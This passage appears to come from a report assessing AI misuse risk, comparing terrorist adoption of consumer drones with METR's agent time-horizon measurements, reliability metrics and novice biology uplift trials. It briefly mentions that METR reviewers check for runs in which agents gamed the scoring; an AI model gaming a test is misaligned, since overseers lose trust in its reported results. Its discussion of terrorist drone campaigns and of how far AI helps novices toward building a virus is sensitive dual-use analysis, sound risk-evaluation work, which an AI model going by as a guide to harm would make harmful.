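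| Simple to use | Yes for flying, although the group also ran pilot schools |
| Transportable and concealable | Yes: some Mosul residents could neither see nor hear them coming |
| Effective | Partly: few deaths, but serious disruption |
| Useful for many purposes | Yes: filming, surveillance and attack |
| No longer cutting-edge | Mostly: ordinary consumer goods, but only a few years old |
| Part of a cluster of new technologies | Yes: digital cameras, satellite navigation and online video |
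| Symbolically resonant | Yes: the group filled its propaganda with drone footage |
| Open to unexpected uses | Yes: manufacturers had hobbyists and photographers in mind |

Symbolism may explain why the Islamic State used a weapon that killed so few people. People associate air power with states, and the group claimed to be one. Other groups had mostly kept their drones secret, as Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *ISIS Drone Sovereignty* points out, but the Islamic State publicised its drones heavily.

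The close fit is weaker evidence for Cronin's theory than it seems. She built the theory mainly on dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle, which she chose because they had spread so widely, and the traits that successful weapons share may also describe many that never caught on. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews with a reply from Cronin, the political scientist Deborah Avant objects that almost all the traits also make a technology good for harmless uses. In response to a separate question about her choice of cases, Cronin replies that the book also examines explosives that failed to spread. That helps with the selection problem, but the list still has no weights or thresholds. Quadcopters had nearly all of these traits in Paris and Chicago as well as in Mosul, so the traits can't explain why the attacks happened where they did.

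Cronin's two historical cases are more informative about access. The Kalashnikov was already dependable and easy to use when the Soviet army adopted it in 1948. The Soviet Union kept it even from its North Korean allies during the Korean War, and it spread around the world only after Soviet leaders began to export it and license its production. Rebels therefore misused it only once they could get it, long after it had become reliable. Dynamite shows a similar pattern. According to War on the Rocks, the vast majority of the 1,291 reported bombings in Cronin's data happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory.

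### Territory, money, supply and organisation

Territory is the strongest rival explanation. All four groups that Rassler found to have sustained drone programmes in 2016 held land. Land gave the Islamic State factories, captured weapons and places to train, and it put enemy troops a short flight away. Haugstvedt links the high number of attacks in 2017 almost entirely to the defence of Mosul and Raqqa, and the attacks faded as the group lost both cities.

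Holding territory wasn't enough without consumer drones, though. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka held land for years and had a record of inventive attacks, including bombing an air base from light aircraft they had smuggled in and reassembled. Rassler was surprised to find no sign that they had tried drones. One possible reason is that capable commercial models arrived only as the group was collapsing. Another is that the Tigers preferred piloted aircraft.

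Money is a weaker explanation. The Islamic State was rich by the standards of armed groups, but much poorer groups could also afford to spend thousands of dollars a month on drones. By comparison, the US Defense Department started a $700 million programme to counter small drones.

Supply networks helped the Islamic State use drones at scale. Rassler traces purchases of drones and related equipment to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. The timing of efforts to disrupt these networks suggests that no single one was essential. In December 2015 a US strike killed one of the main organisers and police in several countries arrested his associates, yet the campaign peaked more than a year later. Further arrests came in late September 2017, after the attacks had collapsed.

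There is better evidence that organisation contributed to the sudden rise in the Islamic State's drone use. Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* describes 21 internal documents from Mosul. They include forms from 2015 with a checklist for each flight and space to record what happened. Rassler infers from the documents that the group had planned for at least a year before the rise. A group that records its failures can become more reliable while using the same consumer drones as everyone else.

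The decline has too many possible causes to separate. In the summer of 2017, US aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders. Coalition troops received equipment to stop drones, and DJI programmed its drones not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria. Meanwhile, the Islamic State was losing its cities. Most plausibly, consumer drones made the campaign possible, and the group's territory and organisation determined its size. In *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, Dass (2026) likewise attributes drone adoption to both factors inside a group and enablers outside it.

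### Why few attacks followed elsewhere at first

Many analysts expected the method to spread to Western cities. RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) was more sceptical, because the Islamic State had long struggled to repeat abroad what it could do in its own territory. As of October 2016, Rassler had found no drone plots by individual sympathisers outside that territory. The Middle East and North Africa accounted for 91.3% of the attacks Haugstvedt recorded up to the end of 2023.

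Shops in Europe and North America were selling the same drones to anyone, but ease of use was not enough to make misuse common there. One reason is that the drone was only the easy part of the attack. Stratfor's *When Drones Attack* argued in 2018 that attackers also needed resources that are plentiful in war zones and scarce elsewhere. A product can make one step of a project very simple while the whole project stays almost as hard as before.

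Failure also has far worse consequences for an attacker in peacetime. A fighter in Mosul whose drone crashed lost a cheap machine and could launch another, but a plotter in a Western city risks prison before the first flight. Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned in 2011 to attack the Pentagon with remote-controlled aircraft, believed he was working for al-Qaeda but was dealing only with the FBI. A plotter in the West can also choose simpler weapons, much as card thieves ignored the attack on European PINs while an easier fraud was available.

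### What later wars changed

Drone attacks by non-state groups passed their 2017 peak in 2023. Haugstvedt counts 1,122 attacks from 2006 to 2023, including 431 by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Groups with ties to Iran account for 53.9% of the total. Much of the growth therefore came from state-backed groups, often using larger aircraft than shops sell, so consumer drones do not explain all of it. The clearer evidence of spread comes from Myanmar and Mexico. Myanmar had 27 recorded attacks, mostly by rebels fighting the junta that took power in 2021. Mexico had 22, by or between drug cartels, though Mexican officials report many more. In both countries the groups using drones were already fighting, and many controlled some territory.

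These weapons were not especially reliable. Across all groups, 50.8% of attacks reached their target and defenders stopped 37.3%; the outcome of the rest is unknown. *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?* (Haugstvedt and Jacobsen, 2020) covered 440 earlier cases, of which defenders stopped 21%. If the newer data kept the original coding of those cases, defenders stopped nearly half of the attacks added since. Attacks became more common even as a larger share failed, as the cost-of-failure view predicts for a weapon that risks no pilot. The failure rate rose partly because the mix of attackers changed, and the Houthis often targeted countries and ships with strong air defences.

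Most attacks caused little harm. The dataset records 494 deaths, but about 200 came from two attacks that also involved missiles. Without those two, the average is roughly one death for every two attacks with known casualties.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the war in Ukraine has publicly shown what small commercial drones can do. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* warns that extremist groups may copy methods from that war, and emphasises how easily drone attacks scale and how little risk the operator runs. Interest outside war zones seems to have grown. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, report that violent plots involving drones rose sharply over five years. The Jamestown Foundation's *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone-Actor Terrorism* describes recent plots by individuals and small cells in Europe, North America and Asia, and predicts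 that panic will be a larger effect than physical damage. Both describe plots and attempts, so they are better evidence that more people want to use drones than that more of them succeed.

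## How often AI agents succeed as tasks get longer

Researchers can measure how reliably an AI agent completes a computer task by resetting the task and letting the agent try again. Nobody can rerun a drone attack, although records show roughly what share of attacks reached their targets. The best-known measurements of AI agents are METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed at a stated rate. METR's tasks are harmless, mostly ordinary software work, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse. But they do show the gap between the length of task an agent can sometimes complete and the length it can complete reliably, and roughly how long it takes for agents to become reliable at tasks they could once complete only sometimes.

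### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the first version of METR's study, used 170 tasks and more than 800 timed attempts by people. The shortest tasks take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, converting data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

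An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and a program scores the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent gets six separate runs at each task, and reviewers check for runs in which it gamed the scoring. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent takes. The agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

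The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for a more capable agent, and β measures how fast its odds fall as tasks get longer, since each doubling of t subtracts β from the right side. At 50% success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one and the logarithm is 1.39. Subtracting one case from the other gives

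80% horizon / 50% horizon = 2^(−1.39/β)

The gap between the two horizons therefore depends only on β. The roughly fivefold gap that Kwa and colleagues found corresponds to a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55.

### The newest figures

In the March 2025 study, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little more than threefold a year. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from press coverage of the update, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months,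 or grows tenfold a year. The work-week figure is presumably a 50% horizon, since that is METR's usual headline figure. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it is now around one working day.

These numbers give a rough estimate of the time between an AI agent's first run of successes and reliable success. The 80% horizon has to grow fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, to reach today's 50% horizon. That took about sixteen months at the old pace and takes a little over eight at the new one. Going from 50% to 99% on tasks of a given length would take 7.7 doublings, or about 28 months at the new pace, if the same curve holds up to 99%.

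Eight months is short compared with the delays in the older cases, such as the eight-year gap in armed drone attacks after 2006. If the estimate is roughly right, and agents do as well on harmful tasks as on software tasks, a developer gains less than a year by adding safeguards at 80% success instead of 50%. The wait for 99% is much longer, and we know least about that part of the curve.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

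METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks. The tasks would have to be very short, since agents don't succeed that often on longer ones. Short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to measure reliably how long people take to do them. The result would also be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks.

Scoring errors and small numbers of runs make high success rates hard to measure. If the scoring program for one task in a hundred wrongly rejects correct answers, a perfect agent scores 99%, the same as a correctly scored agent that fails one task in a hundred. And an agent with an 89% chance of success at a task gets six runs out of six right about half the time, so six successes are weak evidence for a 99% success rate.

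METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is a reasonable but untested guess. Horizons at higher reliability matter most for attackers who lose a great deal when an attempt fails. Some of the break-even rates calculated earlier were above 90%, which is higher than any success rate at which METR measures horizons.

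### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord's half-life model, from 2025, offers a way to work out the horizons that METR can't measure. If risk is constant throughout a task, as the model assumes, an agent's chance of success falls by half with each added stretch of a fixed length, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. The fixed length is the 50% horizon, T₅₀, so the chance of finishing a task of length t is

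p = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = T₅₀ × log₂(1/p)

For 80% reliability, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, which gives the ratio of about a third. The ratio is 0.0145, or about 1/69, for 99% reliability and about 1/693 for 99.9%. If the model is right, METR can calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon and doesn't need to test for it.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, can serve as a check on Ord's rule. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's time horizons for the model as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The table compares that rule with a logistic curve drawn through METR's two figures.

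| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's success under Ord's rule | GPT-5's success under the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 25% | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 6% | 24% |
| 18 hours 16 minutes | 0.4% | 16% |

On short tasks, the logistic curve predicts lower reliability than Ord's rule does. It puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, compared with two minutes under Ord's rule. On long tasks, it predicts a much higher chance of occasional success, which matters if misuse becomes dangerous when a capability first appears. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, Ord's rule implies that agents' success rate on tasks of a given length passes 1% about ten months before it reaches 50%. A logistic curve with the fivefold gap implies about 28 months. The two curves are similar in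 the middle, but their estimates of when rare successes begin differ by a year and a half.

METR's results favour the logistic curve, but less strongly than the table suggests, because METR read both GPT-5 figures off a fitted logistic curve. The results are still some evidence, since the fit could have produced Ord's ratio of 0.32, with a β of about 0.85, and didn't. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two curves on a separate set of mathematical programming puzzles. Both ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient shape that doesn't explain how a model solves a problem, and warns that any fitted horizon depends on the people timed and the kind of task. Most of the evidence lies in the middle of the range, where the choice of curve makes little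 difference.

METR's ratio can also be reconciled with Ord's rule. Suppose risk is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half are easier, with a half-life of 16 hours. Average success then falls to 80% at tasks of about 40 minutes and to 50% at just over three hours. The ratio of those two lengths is 0.22, close to METR's, even though each kind of task follows Ord's rule exactly. The earlier objection to Ord's later claim of falling risk was also based on mixed difficulty. A shallow curve may therefore reflect differences between tasks more than inconsistency in the agent.

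### Dependable tasks behind a middling average

METR's breakdown of GPT-5's results shows that its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which GPT-5 is expected to succeed half the time, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

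A 50% horizon of about two hours thus poorly describes how GPT-5 does on most two-hour tasks. As with Claude Opus 5's results on business tasks, the average doesn't show that the agent already does some tasks dependably. Retries can't get GPT-5 far beyond two-thirds of the tasks unless it has some small chance of succeeding at those it always failed.

"Every time" and "never" refer to only six runs per task. An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task will fail six times in a row 53% of the time, and one with a 1% chance will do so 94% of the time. The third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed could therefore include some on which it would occasionally succeed, which matters if misuse becomes dangerous when a capability first appears. Six runs per task are enough to estimate an average over two hundred tasks, but far too few to rule out a 1% success rate on any one of them.

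The difference between peak capability and reliability is starker in a later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026) discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The model had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR's collection had 19 software engineering tasks that should take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. The relevant count is 14 if misuse becomes dangerous when a capability first appears, but only four if the capability must be reliable.

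This also limits the eight-month estimate above, which is an average over many tasks. Agents might go from always failing one task to always completing it between two releases, with no unreliable period, while their success rate on another stays at 30% for years. METR's breakdown covers one agent at one time, so it can't show how common each pattern is.

### Reliability and accuracy in the Princeton study

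Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve metrics that cover the four parts of reliability described earlier. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose clearly but overall reliability improved little. The leading companies' models scored similarly, so the pattern wasn't limited to one developer.

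Their metric for consistent outcomes is the most relevant here. They run each task several times, call the share of successes p, and calculate

consistency = (2p − 1)²

before averaging over tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting from one gives (2p − 1)². The squaring is why always failing rates as highly as always succeeding. The score is 1 in both cases, 0.64 at a success rate of either 90% or 10%, and zero at 50%.

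Consistency scores treat always failing the same as always succeeding because both are predictable. A business that knows an agent always fails at refunds can assign them to a person, but it has to constantly supervise an agent that fails at random. An agent can therefore be consistent without being accurate. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 was always right on a third and always wrong on another third, so its consistency across those tasks would be at least 0.67 even though its average success rate was around 50%.

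The symmetry can make consistency a misleading measure for misuse. An agent that always passes five tasks out of ten and always fails the other five has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of 1. If a new version still always passes the first five and now passes each of the others half the time, accuracy rises to 75% and consistency falls to 0.5. The new version is more useful to an attacker on five tasks and no less useful on the rest, yet it is less reliable by this metric. Part of the lag that Rabanser and colleagues found could arise this way, as models begin to pass tasks that they used to fail every time.

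It can't be the whole explanation, because the overall score averages several other measures. Robustness is the share of an agent's accuracy that remains when tools fail, data arrive in a different format or somebody rewords the instructions. Predictability compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. Both would matter to an attacker, who can't choose how a target's systems are set up and who benefits from knowing which results to trust. Other parts of the score matter much less to an attacker, such as the penalty Rabanser and colleagues give an agent for taking a different route to the same result. They penalize this partly because varied routes are harder to audit, which an attacker has little reason to do.

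The Princeton result is compatible with METR's finding that 80% horizons have grown about as fast as 50% horizons, because they measure different things. METR's 80% horizon rises whenever an agent does longer tasks dependably, while the Princeton scores are meant to exclude ability. An agent could do ever longer tasks dependably and still be just as erratic on the hardest tasks within its reach.

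Nguyen and Fithian's work supports this reading. When they gave all the AI systems in METR's data the same β, the curve predicted held-out results better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. A shared β means that the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is the same for old and new systems. The simpler curve may predict better partly because it is less prone to fitting noise, but the data show no clear sign that newer systems go from mostly succeeding to mostly failing over a narrower range of task lengths.

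I would expect somebody watching for misuse to learn more from METR's kind of measure.

 The number of dangerous tasks that an agent does dependably can grow quickly even while its consistency score stands still.

### Criticism of the time-horizon figures

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. They found that difficulty barely changes as human time increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon is also less certain than it looks, because if tasks of 5 and 25 minutes are about equally hard for an AI, a small change in its success rate can move that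 horizon a long way.

The human times are another weak point. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. The problem is worst for long tasks. When METR enlarged its collection in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It also found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. By May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that collection. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 estimate of 12 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that their human times are mostly estimates too, so the work-week figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

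*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's timings were consistently too high or too low by the typical difference between one person and another. METR also leaves out people who failed. In the largest group of tasks in the 2025 study, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

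Even an error by a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace. It would change when an agent reaches a given task length, but occasional success would still come before dependable success. Errors in β would weaken the argument here more, because β sets the delay between the two. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found suggests that no single β fits tasks of every length.

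### Real work is harder than the tests

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task or whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

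Company data show a similar pattern. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research jobs lasting two to four hours. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Success evidently depends a great deal on the type of work, as well as its length. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two leading ones, on actual work tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

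In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that AI agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work than METR's chart implies. Naam estimates that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is about nine minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours.

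The comparison is indirect because the longer figures are conversions from a general index of AI capability, not METR measurements of those models. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could do, an objection that Naam discusses. If a fifth of the jobs that employees hand over are impossible as described, average success can't exceed 80% however short the jobs are, and the 80% horizon falls to almost nothing. Several sources still agree that agents are less reliable at real work than METR's headline figures imply, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

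### From software tasks to misuse

Some of this applies to computer crime. METR's collection includes cybersecurity tasks, and an agent that can debug an unfamiliar system for hours without losing track of the task has skills an intruder would want. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software than the staff who maintained it. METR's horizons are based on people without that familiarity, so they exaggerate what an agent can do compared with an experienced employee, but they may suit a comparison with an intruder, who is also new to the network.

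Long horizons matter more for some crimes than others. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many agents could divide them. By the same reasoning, a fraud that repeats one short exchange with thousands of strangers is a short task, and an agent with a modest horizon may do it reliably. A months-long intrusion into one well-defended organisation is a long task because each step depends on the earlier ones.

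METR's tests leave out live defenders, so an agent's success rate in a real attack could be much lower. Simulated attacks can measure that rate more directly. METR's tests resemble work in chemistry and biology even less, because they involve no physical tasks. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The tests also don't measure how much a beginner would gain from using a model, especially in work that the beginner has to carry out by hand. METR's staff choose the software around each model, try it on practice tasks and fix avoidable problems before the scored runs, in which the agent works alone. The resulting horizon measures what an agent can do when specialists have set it up.

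## Laboratory trials with novices in biology

An AI model that reliably answers biology questions may still not reliably help a novice in the laboratory. The novice has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and turn the rest into physical steps. This difference became pressing in early 2025, when models began to beat specialists on written tests. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether a novice with o3 could do anything in a laboratory that a novice with a search engine couldn't.

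### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest trial of this question in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group with internet access but no AI.

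Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five basic tasks. Together the tasks represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the materials were low-risk and the virus involved can't reproduce by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous biology questions. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, which was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks.

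Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, so the trial measured something closer to pass@k than to the success rate of a single attempt, where k is the number of tries a person could fit into eight weeks. Failure had few consequences for them. The laboratory supplied the materials, nobody had to hide, and participants earned an hourly wage whether or not they succeeded, with a bonus for staying to the end.

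### What the novices achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four (P = 0.759).

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
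| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users and 63% of the others succeeded at growing cells, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison leaves out people who dropped out after being randomly assigned to groups, and it is one of several that Hong and colleagues made. AI users also grew cells about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

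Counting only finished tasks hides partial progress, so Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of assembling DNA. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear throughout and nobody can complete a late step without the early ones. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

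AI seems to have helped most with getting started. Its users asked for their first laboratory materials sooner than the internet group did, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A project that stops two-thirds of the way through is of no use to someone planning harm. With more than eight weeks, a person might still turn faster early progress into a finished result, but the trial couldn't test this.

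### How much nine completions can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If two more AI users had done so, their group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8% against 6.6%. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

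Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in a single model that allows for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, and five tasks are a small sample for predicting the effect on a sixth.

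Even at the upper bound, multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by 2.62 gives only about 17%, so about five out of six novices would still have failed. The trial can't show whether the AI of mid-2025 doubled a novice's chances of success, but it makes it quite unlikely that AI had enabled novices to succeed reliably.

Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30% and 40%. Four of the 77 novices with AI finished, which is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%, so the 27% forecast was too high. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25,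 which is within the trial's confidence interval. They clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but the trial doesn't settle whether they also overestimated how much AI would help.

Active Site attributes the low completion rate to the way the chances of success on the three core tasks multiply together. Only people who had succeeded at growing cells could try to produce the virus, so finishing depended on producing the virus and assembling the DNA. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four people with AI and five without it did. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a few novices were good at all the core tasks. For misuse, these few matter more than the average participant.

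The trial is hard to compare with a real attempt at harm because it was easier in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, simplified some of the work, and never required participants to join the separate tasks into one project. But participants couldn't ask another person for help, post questions on a forum or study at home, and somebody with a strong motive would do all three.

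### Novices at a computer

Novices gained much more from AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio that gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 could program and had studied science or engineering. Most of them did one long coding task, either with AI or with only the internet.

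AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with AI. That is still far above the ratio of 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks, although the two studies' uncertainty ranges overlap slightly when both use the same kind of ratio.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Even with AI, the novices got nearly three in four questions wrong. AI-assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four tests for which the study had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well the novices did.

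The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, and novices with AI scored 25.3%, so the novices were getting only part of what the models could offer. The exception was a set of very hard general questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where every participant had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search the literature, one of the things AI is good for.

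The most useful finding for the question of reliability is that novices were overconfident even with AI. When they said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45%, compared with about 35% for equally confident novices without AI. AI improved their judgement a little, but they still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones well enough to know when to try again. A confident mistake that only loses a mark on a computer-based test can waste a week in a laboratory, and the person may never find out which step went wrong.

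This probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write the questions in most biology tests and can judge the answers. A beginner may not know what to ask next. Participants in the laboratory trial sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users came to see AI as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that AI may help novices considerably more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

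### The smaller laboratory trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task was a harmless three-day procedure that biologists carry out routinely. Three of the five AI users completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five others.

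With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A second attempt brought the AI group to four out of five. For the control group, Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more person succeeded, which makes two out of five, but they give the total as three. Staff helped people who got stuck, so neither total measures what a novice can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with uplift.

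The pilot is more valuable for what the staff saw. In an early version, volunteers used a model that could see and talk, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. A correct answer is not much use to a beginner who can't find it in four pages of text, and a test that scores only the model's answers won't detect that problem.

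Anthropic also ran a controlled laboratory trial, with eight people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists the trial's result as no evidence of uplift. With so few participants, the trial was unlikely to detect uplift unless the effect was very large.

### How far the 2025 result still holds

In November 2026, SecureBio and the think tank RAND published a new analysis of the Active Site trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The team read participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on the part of the DNA task in which participants chose materials and a method, which they did entirely on a computer.

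The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because their requests included the right materials. But many had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Based on what they used in their last attempt, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part was 21% on the original count and as high as 41% on the new one.

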